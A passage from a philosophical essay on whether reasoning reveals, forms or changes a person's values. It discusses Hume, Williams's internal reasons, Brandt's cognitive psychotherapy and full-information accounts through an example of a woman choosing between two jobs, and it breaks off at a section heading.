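# Whether Rational Reasoning Can Reveal an Agent's Values Without Changing Them

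## The question and the distinctions it needs

People often use reasoning to work out what they want. They gather facts, picture how an option would turn out, look for contradictions in what they have said, and ask themselves why they care. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists disagree about what this does to those wants. A person who thinks hard and ends up wanting something different may have learned what she cared about all along, or she may have come to care about something new.

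Suppose Ana has two job offers, one that pays considerably more and one that leaves her weekends free. She says she wants the better-paid job. A friend then spends an hour asking her careful questions about her reasons, without telling her anything about either job. Afterwards, Ana says she wants the one with free weekends.

At least five different things could have happened. Ana may have falsely believed that the better-paid firm rarely asks for weekend work, until one of the questions reminded her that an acquaintance there is often in the office on Saturdays. Or she had a vague aim, "a successful career", and decided during the hour whether success meant seniority or being very good at something. Perhaps she had two clear aims that conflicted, money to help her parents and time with her daughter, and had never ranked them until now. Perhaps she used to care about being rich for its own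 sake, and by the end she cared about something else instead. Or the friend thinks that people who chase salaries are shallow, this showed in which answers he followed up, and Ana adopted his values.

### Revealing, forming and changing

A *value* is something an agent cares about for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. Preferences come from values and beliefs together, so a preference can reverse while every value stays the same. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this in *Preference Change* (2023) with two lottery tickets. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one is the winner, and then you prefer it, though you wanted a winning ticket all along. They call the preference between the tickets derived and the underlying preference for a winning ticket fundamental. They also observe that people who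 are repeatedly pressed to justify a preference reach a point where they just like one thing more than another. The preferences people reach at that point roughly correspond to their values.

To *reveal* a value is to make known one the agent had before the reasoning began. To *form* a value is to settle what the agent values where her earlier attitudes left this open. To *change* a value is to replace or remove one she already had.

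If Ana only corrected a belief about Saturdays, her values did not change. The correction may still have revealed one of them. She had talked only about money, and her reversal could show her how much she had been counting on her weekends. If she already knew that, she learned only about the firm in that hour. If she stopped caring about wealth and began to care about something else, her values changed by definition.

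The vague aim is harder to classify. Aims such as career success or loyalty to friends are often vague, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out, and people have to specify them before they can reason about means. Whether specifying an aim reveals a value or forms one depends on how much was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) draws a distinction between gaps in a person's rankings that helps here. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which the person could find by introspection but has not yet reached for lack of knowledge or reflection. Others have several resolutions, and nothing about the person determines which it will be. Some may have none, as when a person is unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. So the hour revealed Ana's value if only one reading of "success"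 fitted everything else she felt, but if seniority and mastery fitted equally well, she formed a value by picking one.

The same distinctions apply to Ana's conflict between her parents and her daughter. She may have cared more about time with her daughter for years without noticing (revealed), never have ranked the two before (formed), or have put her parents first and then reversed the order (changed). She may also have chosen without resolving the conflict. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can stop deliberating and decide while their aims still conflict, in which case Ana made a new choice without acquiring a new value.

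The idea that Ana took over her friend's values concerns where her values came from. Her value changed if his contempt for money replaced her liking for it, but she formed a new one if she had no view about money and absorbed his. Neither would be unusual, since economists' models of how preferences shift have long included social imitation and the influence of parents.

Strohmaier and Messerli count settling an open ranking as one kind of preference change, which is fine for their purposes. But the difference between forming a value and changing one matters a good deal to someone who worries about being talked out of what she cares about, because forming a value doesn't override one she already has.

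### What the two choices leave open

An observer who knew only that Ana chose one job before the conversation and the other after it could not tell these cases apart. An example with invented numbers shows why. In standard decision theory, an option's expected utility is the sum of the worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose the higher salary is worth 10 to Ana, weekend work is worth −20, and she thinks the better-paid job has a 20 per cent chance of requiring weekend work. That job's expected utility is then 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. Suppose the other job is worth 4, so she prefers the better-paid one.

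If the hour raises her estimate of the chance to 50 per cent without changing what she cares about, the value of the better-paid job falls to 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. If her estimate instead stays at 20 per cent but how much she minds losing her weekends rises from 20 to 50, the job's value falls to 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0. She switches in both cases, and by the same margin.

A long enough series of choices can in principle separate a new belief from a new value. Suppose Ana is offered a third job that is certain to involve weekend work. She will take it over the 4-point job once the salary is worth more than 24 to her if only her belief changed, or more than 54 if her value changed. Such a series is much worse at showing whether the value was open beforehand. The simplest way of inferring preferences from choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes it, treats an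 option as at least as good as another whenever the person picks it from a set that contains both. Applied to every possible set, this rule always yields a complete ranking, because the person has to pick something each time. An arbitrary pick by someone with no settled view therefore looks just like a preference. The choices also wouldn't show that Ana got the value from her friend.

Some economists would say it is a mistake to look for a further fact, because preferences are only patterns in choice. On that view, only what Ana picks could settle whether the hour revealed or formed a value. Strohmaier and Messerli disagree. They treat preferences as mental states because people explain what they choose by what they prefer, and talk of preferences could not explain behaviour if it merely redescribed it. The distinction between revealing and forming a value needs something like this, because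 it depends on what was in Ana's mind before anyone asked.

Others accept that there is a fact, and think it is nearly always that the person's tastes stayed the same. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices, incomes and information, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If this holds in every case, then Ana corrected a belief in every version of her hour. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* tests how far this can go with three models. In the first, only the agent's information changes; in the second, her prior beliefs may change too; and in the third, her fundamental desires may also change. The encyclopedia entry gives a reason to doubt that the belief-only models can cover every case, which is that they work only under fairly strong constraints. Even knowing which kind of change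 took place may not be enough to say how a person should act on it. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn takes one formal model of a belief-driven change and one of a change in what the agent wants for its own sake, and fits each to two different stories. Different strategies seem reasonable in the two stories, even though they share the same model.

### Procedure, substance and Hume's claim

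Even once the facts are known, one could still ask whether Ana was rational. *Procedural rationality* concerns how she reached an attitude, whatever its content. For example, it concerns whether she attended to the evidence or followed her reasons through. *Substantive rationality* depends partly on what the attitude is about, so some aims are irrational in themselves. By a substantive standard, caring only about money might make Ana less rational, however carefully she arrived at that aim.

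A *consistency requirement* is a rule about how preferences must fit together. The usual example is transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) illustrates it with desserts: if John prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli, he must prefer tiramisu to cannoli. The rule does not appear to favour any dessert. Philosophers who agree on little else tend to accept such requirements, though whether the requirements are as neutral as they look is disputed.

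Writers use these terms differently. Herbert Simon, the economist who made the procedural–substantive distinction famous, meant something else by it. In a passage that Thorstad (2022) quotes in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Simon defines substantive rationality as the extent to which people choose appropriate courses of action, and procedural rationality as how effective their ways of choosing are, given human limits. Many philosophers understand substantive rationality as responding correctly to reasons, and contrast it with "structural" rationality, which is coherence. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) challenge this analysis of substantive rationality.

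David Hume made the classic case against substantive standards in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 2, Part 3, Section 3. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to want what one admits is the lesser good.

Hume argued that only things that represent something else, as a belief represents the world, can be true or false. A passion (his word for both desires and emotions) represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing, so reason cannot contradict it. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious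 will stop longing for it once he is convinced that it is not. Even in these cases, Hume added, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion. On this view, Ana's friend could correct her belief about Saturdays, but no reasoning could show that she was wrong to love money or weekends.

The *Humean view* is therefore that reason can correct beliefs and the choice of means, but cannot condemn a basic value. This view depends heavily on the premise that desires represent nothing, which philosophers who take desires to be a kind of belief, such as a belief about what is good, reject. Modern Humeans also usually add a requirement that is not in the passage. What Mamou calls moderate Humeanism accepts any single preference and requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. John Broome has argued that this halfway position is untenable. It is doubtful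 that Hume himself would have accepted even the consistency requirement. Some scholars read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including the rule that one should take the means to one's ends.

### Three questions and three positions

Hume's claim is about values, but it is easy to draw conclusions from it about methods for finding them without noticing the change of subject. One question is whether a method of reasoning can be *value-neutral*, favouring no value over another, whoever uses it and whatever they care about. A second is whether a method for finding a person's values can lead to the conclusion that unusual ones are irrational. A third is whether rational agents must care about particular things.

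Even if Hume is right that there is nothing a rational agent must care about, the method Ana's friend used may not be neutral. Asking everyone to imagine their own funeral may well shift nearly all of them towards family and away from money, and nothing in Hume's argument rules that out. A neutral method could also exist if Hume is wrong and every rational agent must care about, say, her own future. Someone using it would record that Ana does not care about hers, without passing a verdict.

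Judgments about which values are irrational can also be mistaken. A popular test keeps only the desires a person would still have if she were calm and well informed. When a bizarre value passes the test, a practitioner may decide that the person wasn't really thinking clearly, and so condemn the value as irrational even if no value is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason raises a related worry, that theories appealing to an ideally coherent agent may rely on hidden assumptions about what such an agent would want. If reason does require certain values, the common ones could be the ones that fail. A method that condemns values for being odd is not neutral, but another method might avoid that fault. A method can also be biased without condemning any value, as the funeral question is.

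According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Michael Smith and Richard Joyce both tie a person's reasons to what she would desire with full information and her conflicts resolved, but this shared test does not settle whether everyone would end up with the same desires. Smith expects that they would, whatever they started with, while Joyce thinks the final desires depend on the initial ones.

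There are three broad positions on these questions. The first is that reasoning can uncover a person's values without changing them. Like this position, Bernard Williams's account of sound deliberation and Richard Brandt's of "cognitive psychotherapy" start from what a person already wants, but Williams thought that deliberation can add and remove motivations, and Brandt expected his procedure to extinguish some desires. The second position is that, while reasoning, people form many of the values they think they are finding. *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (Hill, 2008) opens with a joke that illustrates this view, in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, a second calls them as they are, and a third insists that they "ain't nothing till I call them". The third position, held by Christine Korsgaard and other defenders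 of *constitutivism*, is that being an agent at all commits a person to certain norms or aims, so sound reasoning would lead Ana to them whichever job she wanted at the start.

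## The view that reasoning can uncover values and leave them as they are

The case for this view begins with how often people are mistaken about what they want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Loeb (1995) gives two lighter examples in the first person. His desire to see a man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused, and his desire to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Loeb observes that the later desire seems to be an improvement on the earlier one, and that the information seems responsible. The things he cared about for their own sake may not have changed. He could still want guilty men punished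 and a better income, and have been mistaken only about which man was the accused and which job paid more.

The philosopher David Enoch used the example of a watch to explain why it makes sense to correct people's errors before taking their word for something. The 2005 passage appears in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern. A watch tracks the time only when it is working properly, so anyone who wants to know the time has a reason to check the battery. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Enoch was criticising philosophers who think that a person's idealised reactions make things valuable, because they cannot explain the idealising in this way. Someone who thinks that reasoning uncovers values can explain it, because on her view the values were already there, and false beliefs and inattention get in the way of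 recognising them.

Bernard Williams and Richard Brandt each described in some detail how reasoning might proceed from what a person already wants.

### Williams's sound deliberative route

Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, asked what it takes for someone to have a reason to do something. In his later wording, quoted by Sobel (2001) in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, a person has a reason to act only if he could reach the decision to act "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". Those motivations make up the person's *motivational set*, in which Williams included desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and habits of evaluation. He stressed that none of these has to be selfish.

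A deliberative route is not sound if it depends on a false belief. Williams's example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it. He is wrong, although he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. People can also have reasons they don't know about, either because they are missing a fact or because they are unaware of an element of their own motivational set. In the second case, deliberation can reveal a value in the full sense. Williams added that an unconscious motive gives someone a reason to act only if the action is rationally related to it, and that some unconscious motives are related to what people do only symbolically.

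Williams was cautious about crediting people with hidden values. He considered a person who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. Others may still say he has a reason to take it, thinking that at some level he must want to be well. If they are right, good questions might reveal that wish. But Williams allowed that they could be wrong. If the man really has no interest in his health, his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and deliberating from his other motives would not lead him to care, then in Williams's sense he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams added that people will seldom be in a position to know all of this. Still, he did not treat wanting to be healthy as a condition of reasoning well.

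Deliberation includes more than working out how to get something. Williams denied that merely discovering that one thing causes another is practical reasoning. He thought someone reasons practically when she concludes that an action is the most convenient, economical or pleasant way to satisfy one of her motivations, because her other motivations help determine what is convenient or pleasant. For example, if Ana, who was choosing between a better-paid job and one with free weekends, wants to help her parents, she might compare sending them money every month with paying off their mortgage.

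She could also look for an order in which to pursue her aims, such as working three years in the better-paid job and then moving. If no order reconciles them, she can ask which matters more to her. Williams insisted that this does not require treating the aims as sources of different amounts of a single good. She can also make a vague aim specific. Williams's example is deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants entertainment. Finally, she can imagine in detail what an outcome would be like. A person may believe he has a reason to promote some development only because he has not pictured it concretely enough, and he may stop wanting it once he does.

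Other ways of acquiring a motivation fall outside this account. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams supposed that the family say there is a reason for Owen to enlist, and would still say so if they learned that nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist. He argued that for this claim to be true, rational deliberation would have to make Owen want to enlist whatever he wanted at the start. But then there is no motivation for him to deliberate from. The family's rhetoric might move Owen to want to enlist and to believe he had a reason to, but he would not have got there by deliberating correctly. Williams thought it sensible to call people selfish, cruel or imprudent for lacking a motive one thinks they should have, but he considered it bluff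 to call them irrational for that.

Philosophers disagree about why Williams thought all reasons must start from existing motivations, and whether he was entitled to think so. On the usual reading, he relied on the idea that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. Sobel replies that this idea is either too weak or merely restates the conclusion. Suppose someone has no interest in counting blades of grass but would acquire one after radical brain surgery. Considerations in favour of counting grass could then explain her behaviour, so requiring only a possible explanation does not rule them out as reasons. To exclude the surgery, Williams has to add that the explanation must run through sound deliberation, which is the thesis he set out to prove. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues instead that Williams began by analysing what people believe when they believe something is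 a reason, which is that it explains why they would act if they deliberated soundly.

Both sides of this argument can accept that reasoning can reveal values. A philosopher who thinks Owen has a reason to enlist can still agree that, if Owen reasons from what he already cares about, he will find out how much he hates the army.

### What happens when deliberation changes the set

Williams thought that an agent's motivational set could change. Deliberation can remove a desire by exposing the false belief behind it or by making its object vivid, and imagination can create new possibilities and new desires. He also allowed that other people's persuasion may prompt the imagining. This seems to be a problem for the view that reasoning leaves values as they are.

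Separating desires for means from desires for ends resolves much of the problem. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, calls a desire motivated if it depends on another desire through reasoning, and unmotivated if it doesn't. This is close to Strohmaier and Messerli's distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. If someone wants to take the number 5 bus to get to the beach and learns that it doesn't go there, she should stop wanting to take it, but her desire to go to the beach can stay the same. A person's motivational set can gain and lose any number of motivated desires in this way while her values remain the same.

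Tubert uses the distinction to build a version of Williams's account that comes close to pure revealing. She asks what a soundly deliberating version of the person would advise the actual person to do. This advice model comes from Michael Smith and others, and its standard example is a squash player so angry at losing that she would hit her opponent in the face with the racquet if she went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational player would shake hands, but a rational adviser who knew how angry the actual player was would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Tubert's adviser must treat the person's unmotivated desires as part of the situation, like her physical abilities, and may criticise only desires that rest on other desires. This adviser could tell Ana that the better-paid job would take up her weekends, but could not tell her to stop caring about money.

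Not everything on Williams's list fits this pattern. Suppose Ana has always wanted to run a department, and not for the pay or status. When she pictures an ordinary week of budgets and appraisals, she loses the desire, though she can't name any false belief she had held. A defender of the view might answer that Ana had wanted a job she pictured vaguely and inaccurately, and that imagining the real one showed her she had never valued it. That may be right, but one can say the same about any desire that disappears under reflection, and then no case could count as reasoning changing a value. The answer therefore needs separate evidence of what appealed to her, such as how she described the job beforehand. If she had always talked about teaching younger colleagues, and the week she pictured contained no teaching, her desire rested on a mistake. If she had known about the budgets all along and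 looked forward to them, she seems to have stopped valuing the work.

Weighing two aims or specifying a vague one raises a different difficulty for this view, because doing so can settle questions that were open before. Williams also wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and a conversion clearly replaces values.

So his admission defeats the claim that sound deliberation never changes a value, but not the more modest claim that particular pieces of deliberation can reveal a value without changing it, as when someone discovers that he wants to be well after all. There is also still some protection against being talked out of one's values, because each step has to start from something the person already cares about, and the family's rhetoric doesn't. This protection is weaker when persuasion works by prompting the imagination.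 A relative who chose which scenes Owen pictured could influence him a good deal without using rhetoric.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Tubert's adviser has to leave alone a person's desires for things they want for their own sake, but Brandt thought that facts could dislodge such desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what it is rational to desire. He called his procedure for finding out which desires are rational "cognitive psychotherapy", or value-free reflection. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is unfortunate, because Brandt did not mean any actual school of therapy. He took from therapists' methods only the parts that confront someone with facts and logic.

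The procedure applies to desires for ends, which Brandt identifies by asking whether the desire would persist if the person stopped thinking about the likely consequences of getting what she wants. A miser's desire for money would pass this test, but the desire of someone who wants money only for what it buys would fail.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, lists the information Brandt allowed: the propositions accepted by the science of the person's day, other factual propositions for which there is publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. The person must consider every item that would have a specific effect on her desires. This requirement matters for neutrality because it would rule out a friend bringing up only the drawbacks of wealth, even if everything he mentioned was true.

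In Brandt's definition, the person confronts the desire with relevant information by "repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the targets of this process as idiosyncratic associations from childhood, which people pick up by conditioning and then generalise too widely. Brandt thought many faulty desires come from these associations, and the repetition makes sense because someone who has associated two things for thirty years will probably not stop after reading the facts once.

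Brandt then ruled out any reliance on evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, artificially induced states such as relaxation, or anyone's prestige. Sennett explains that each of these could bring somebody's values into the process, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to have an effect. A desire counts as rational if it would survive the procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and as irrational if it cannot survive.

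Suppose Ana wants a large bank balance for its own sake. When she was a child, her parents fought whenever money ran short, and a low balance has alarmed her ever since. She collects the relevant facts: her rent is a quarter of the lower salary, her savings would last a year, and she and her husband did not argue more during the two years when they earned least. Each time she looks at the two offers and feels the old alarm, she pictures these facts in detail. Her friend doesn't praise her for it or remark that sensible people care less about money. After some weeks she no longer wants a larger balance than she needs, so by Brandt's test her desire for one was irrational.

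She does the same with her wish to spend Saturdays with her daughter. She pictures the rainy ones, the boredom, the quarrels over homework, and the income she gives up, and she considers that in five years her daughter will probably prefer to be with friends. She goes over all this just as often and still wants the Saturdays, so that desire is rational.

The procedure changed Ana's values, even if the facts she used were value-free. She used to care about the balance for its own sake and now she doesn't, though one could say she discovered that this value depended on an old association that could not withstand the facts. Piper describes a case in which the person doesn't even learn anything new. A twenty-year-old knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but sixty is too far away for him to worry about much. If facts and logic extinguish his desire to start smoking,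 they do so by becoming vivid to him.

Brandt's strongest claim is that his method is neutral between values and removes only those that do not survive exposure to the facts. Most objections to him concern whether the method achieves even that.

### What it proves that a desire survives

Some desires survive exposure to facts because nothing would shift them. Sennett gives the examples of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. Their desires count as rational by Brandt's test, as would all the desires of someone so severely psychotic that no cognitive method works on him. Brandt had already acknowledged that some desires may resist extinction because the person learned them so firmly at an early age, and accepted that they are rational by his definition.

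Piper traces the difficulty to how Brandt decided which information is relevant. Brandt counted a fact as relevant to a desire if it would affect the desire. If someone wants to drink himself into oblivion, reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, and wants it just as much as before, then on this view the findings were irrelevant to his desire, and nobody can criticise him for not taking them seriously. Piper compares this with John Stuart Mill's view that people who have experienced two pleasures can tell which is higher. Mill's readers can take these people's verdict either to detect which pleasure is higher or to make it higher. Brandt's position is like the second reading, because he held that surviving exposure to the facts is what makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survives.

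Asking whether a desire ought to have faded in view of the facts might repair the account, but it would require a standard for which desires ought to fade, and Brandt was trying to avoid such a standard. He could also reply that calling a desire "rational" means less than his critics suppose. He defined a rational desire as one that is not irrational, and said explicitly that lacking such a desire need not be irrational. Sennett makes this reply easier to accept by proposing a third category. Desires that the procedure removes would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it does not affect would be neither. The drinker's craving would then not count as rational.

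This helps with the label more than with finding out what the drinker values. He may hate his craving and wish to be free of it, and his love for the family he has lost may also remain after he considers the facts. He cannot learn from the procedure which of the two expresses what he cares about, because it shows only that both remain.

A desire's disappearance can also be misleading. Brandt faced the worry that enough repetition might wear away almost any desire. A person who pictured his favourite meal four hundred times might well go off it, but it would be odd to conclude that his liking for it had been a mistake. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the book that contains her chapter, Piper quotes Brandt's answer that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". She objects that "would" and "actually" conflict, so Brandt has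 not distinguished desires that really would fade from desires that one can merely conceive of fading. That seems too harsh, because whether a lump of sugar would dissolve in this cup is a matter of fact even if nobody drops it in. But she makes a good practical complaint that often nobody can know which desires would fade until someone tries, while Brandt wanted to say in advance that benevolent desires are rational.

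Piper also argues that Brandt conflated conditioning with deliberation, and that he really distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. This matters for anyone using his procedure to discover values. Ana learns something about her desire for a large balance if she loses it because she sees that nothing she feared would happen, but not if she loses it because she is sick of thinking about it, and Brandt's test doesn't distinguish these cases. Sennett also doubts that Brandt was entitled to separate the cognitive parts of therapies from the rest. If patients changed under treatments that combined information with encouragement and relaxation, their recovery doesn't show what the information alone would have done.

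### Choosing how to present a fact

Brandt controlled which facts enter the process much more tightly than how the person represents them. Velleman objects that one fact can be represented in several ways, which may move the same person differently. Suppose the better-paid job would take fourteen Saturdays a year. Ana can picture her daughter waiting by the door on one of them, or a calendar with thirty-eight Saturdays left free. Both pictures are accurate, and she can make both as vivid as she likes. If the first leaves her wanting the other job and the second doesn't, then the requirement that facts be represented in an "ideally vivid" way does not determine what she would want, and whoever picks the picture influences the result.

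The best reply is to require all the accurate representations and count only the desires that stay the same under all of them. Ana's wish to be with her daughter might well pass this test, even if exactly how much she would pay for a Saturday depended on which picture came last. A defender would then say that the wish is one of her values and that its exact strength was never settled. This position is reasonable, but it does not give a complete answer. It also assumes that one can assemble the representations without favouring some of them. There are indefinitely many ways to describe a Saturday, and anyone who selects the "natural" ones relies on a sense of what matters about it.

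Norman Daniels raised a more general objection, which Sennett summarises in a note. According to Daniels, Brandt demanded that any justification in ethics rest on facts and logic alone, and also that a moral code appeal to desires the person actually has or would rationally have, so that it is not alien to her. Daniels argued that Brandt could not consistently hold to both demands. They are at least awkward together, because the second is not a finding of science or a principle of logic. It looks like a value, and a contestable one, since Owen Wingrave's family would reject it.

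Someone who only wants to know what Ana cares about can avoid most of this. The demand that a code appeal to her desires belongs to Brandt's theory of morality, and Ana can go through the facts about her two jobs without accepting it. But she cannot then say that the surviving desires are good or justified because they survived, since that claim needs the rest of Brandt's theory, which would bring the conflict back.

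### Whether anyone could survey every possible life

Full-information accounts are related to Brandt's procedure but more ambitious. As Norlin (1995) explains the term, a *full-information account* identifies a person's good with roughly what she would choose for her own life if she completely understood, in imagination as well as in intellect, her situation and the different courses her life could take. Peter Railton, as Loeb quotes him, defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". These theories concern what is good for someone rather than what she values, but they require the same sort of imagined adviser as a method that claims to find all of a person's values by removing her ignorance.

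Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". Gwern's post reconstructs the argument as a series of cases. Suppose Ana's informed self must compare life in a monastery with life as a touring musician. If she has lived neither, she lacks information that only experience can give. If she lives one after the other, the first affects how she experiences the second. After ten years on the road, she would not learn what the monastery's silence is like for someone who has known little else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each while living it, and those judgements may conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations these accounts remove play a fundamental role in shaping how people can value things at all.

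Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She starts from the common thought that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. She argues that becoming fully informed might change someone so much that the resulting judgements would have no authority for her. She also objects that full information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, when she may have ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, answers that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivational system, so an informed version of her would take them into account. This answers the objection about ideals, but it doesn't show that the original person has any reason to treat the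 informed person's preferences as her own.

Other replies lower the standard. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell compares the task with ranking flavours of ice cream, which people do well enough without being exact, and that Anton Tupa denies that one has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. A commenter on the post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, instead restricts the adviser, arguing that what an informed self could reliably convey to the actual person limits what it could reasonably want her to want, so an adviser who had loved the monastery but could not explain why would have nothing to offer Ana.

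Brandt asked for much less than omniscience. He limited the information to accepted science and publicly available evidence, so his method doesn't require a survey of every possible life. Loeb finds this restriction implausible in a theory of what is good for someone, because a person's good would then vary with the science of the day. The restriction seems more acceptable in a method for finding values, where the result can be provisional. Suppose Ana is choosing between two jobs. She can talk to people who hold them and visit both offices. If what she learns convinces her that she cares about her weekends, she doesn't also need to know how she would feel living a very different life, such as a monk's. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments count heavily against discovering everything a person values from a single standpoint, but much less against discovering one thing she values.

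### What makes deliberation sound

All these methods distinguish good reasoning from bad. In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Lillehammer (2000) asks whether a person's present desires determine what counts as sound deliberation for her, and argues that Williams and his followers cannot accept either answer.

Suppose that her desires do determine which ways of deliberating are sound. On one version of this view, a way of deliberating is sound if she wants to deliberate that way. But people can endorse principles that nobody could follow. Someone who resolved to act only on false beliefs, for example, would have to rely on true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. On another version, a way of deliberating is sound if it promotes what she wants. But a person can reason badly and still get what she wants by luck. A third version, that the right way to deliberate is whichever way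 she would favour after deliberating soundly, is circular.

Williams did try to ground part of the standard in the person's own motivations. He claimed that sound deliberation includes true beliefs because every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel, in his 2001 paper, objects that Williams gave no argument for this, although he demanded one from anyone who wanted to build morality into rational deliberation. The claim would not help even if it were true. If all rational people wanted to look at great works of art rather than imitations, it would not follow that sound deliberation takes place in front of great works of art. Sobel finds Rosati's "two-tier" view more promising. It holds that what someone would want under certain ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would care about that fact when reflecting in the best conditions ordinarily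 available to her. This lets a person reject an idealised self whose wants do not matter to her. But someone still has to specify which ordinary conditions are best for reflection, and Lillehammer could repeat his question about those.

Now suppose the standard does not depend on Ana's desires. Lillehammer points out that deliberating is something people do. If Ana ought to deliberate in a certain way whatever she wants, she has at least one reason for action that does not come from her desires. Williams denied that such reasons exist. Appealing to an ideal adviser doesn't avoid this problem, because the adviser also has to deliberate in some ways rather than others.

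A defender of Williams could question whether a standard for deliberation gives anyone a reason to deliberate. The rules for a valid proof in geometry don't depend on anyone's wishes, but they give no one a reason to prove a theorem. Similarly, rules might settle which conclusions Ana would reach by sound deliberation without requiring her to deliberate. Even if Lillehammer is right about reasons, he establishes only a requirement on how people think. A rule against relying on false beliefs does not require Ana to care about her parents, her daughter or money, and someone who accepted the rule could still agree with Hume that no basic value is contrary to reason.

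Other rules are harder to regard as neutral. Lillehammer notes that philosophers who broadly agree with Williams disagree about what sound deliberation requires. Gilbert Harman requires unity and coherence among a person's beliefs and desires. Williams requires extensive imaginative awareness but not coherence, and Michael Smith requires the reverse. The same person, with the same starting desires, could therefore be beyond criticism on Williams's account and at fault on Smith's.

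Lillehammer also describes a bad deliberator who cannot imagine how his actions affect other people, and who might have different motives if he could. Anyone who makes vivid imagining a condition of sound reasoning will expect it to make this man kinder, and may well welcome the change. A rule requiring him to imagine every consequence equally vividly, including those for himself, would be fairer. But no fact about the world determines how vividly he must imagine a stranger's misfortune for it to be equal to his own.

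## The view that reasoning forms the values it claims to find

Reasoning can uncover a value only if the value already exists. Ana may know that she cares about money and free time but have no settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other.

Suppose, for example, that she scores the better-paid job, A, at 8 out of 10 for pay and 3 for free time, and the other job, B, at 4 for pay and 8 for free time. If she gives pay a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and free time the remaining 1 − *w*, job A scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and job B scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. Job A scores higher only if *w* exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

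Suppose that Ana's feelings, habits and past choices rule out any weight below 0.4 or above 0.7, but do not favour one weight in that range over another. Her friend begins by asking about her rent, and everything she considers afterwards reminds her of bills. She settles on a weight of 0.65, which gives A 6.25 and B 5.4. If he had begun by asking how she spends her evenings, she would have settled on 0.45, which gives A 5.25 and B 6.2. Only the order of his questions differs between the two cases, and he tells her nothing false in either.

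Ana formed a value in that hour, and the order of the questions determined whether she settled on 0.65 or 0.45. She had no earlier answer to replace, and nothing about her beforehand made 0.65 right and 0.45 wrong, so her reasoning neither changed a value nor revealed one. If she had ended up at 0.8, her friend would have changed her values, because her earlier attitudes ruled that weight out.

The same conversation could still reveal something about a different pair of jobs. If B scored 6 for pay instead of 4, its total would be 8 − 2*w*, and A would score higher only if *w* exceeded 5/7, or about 0.71. Ana would then favour B at every weight her attitudes allow. She might not have noticed this, and careful questions in either order could show her.

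### Preferences that people construct when asked

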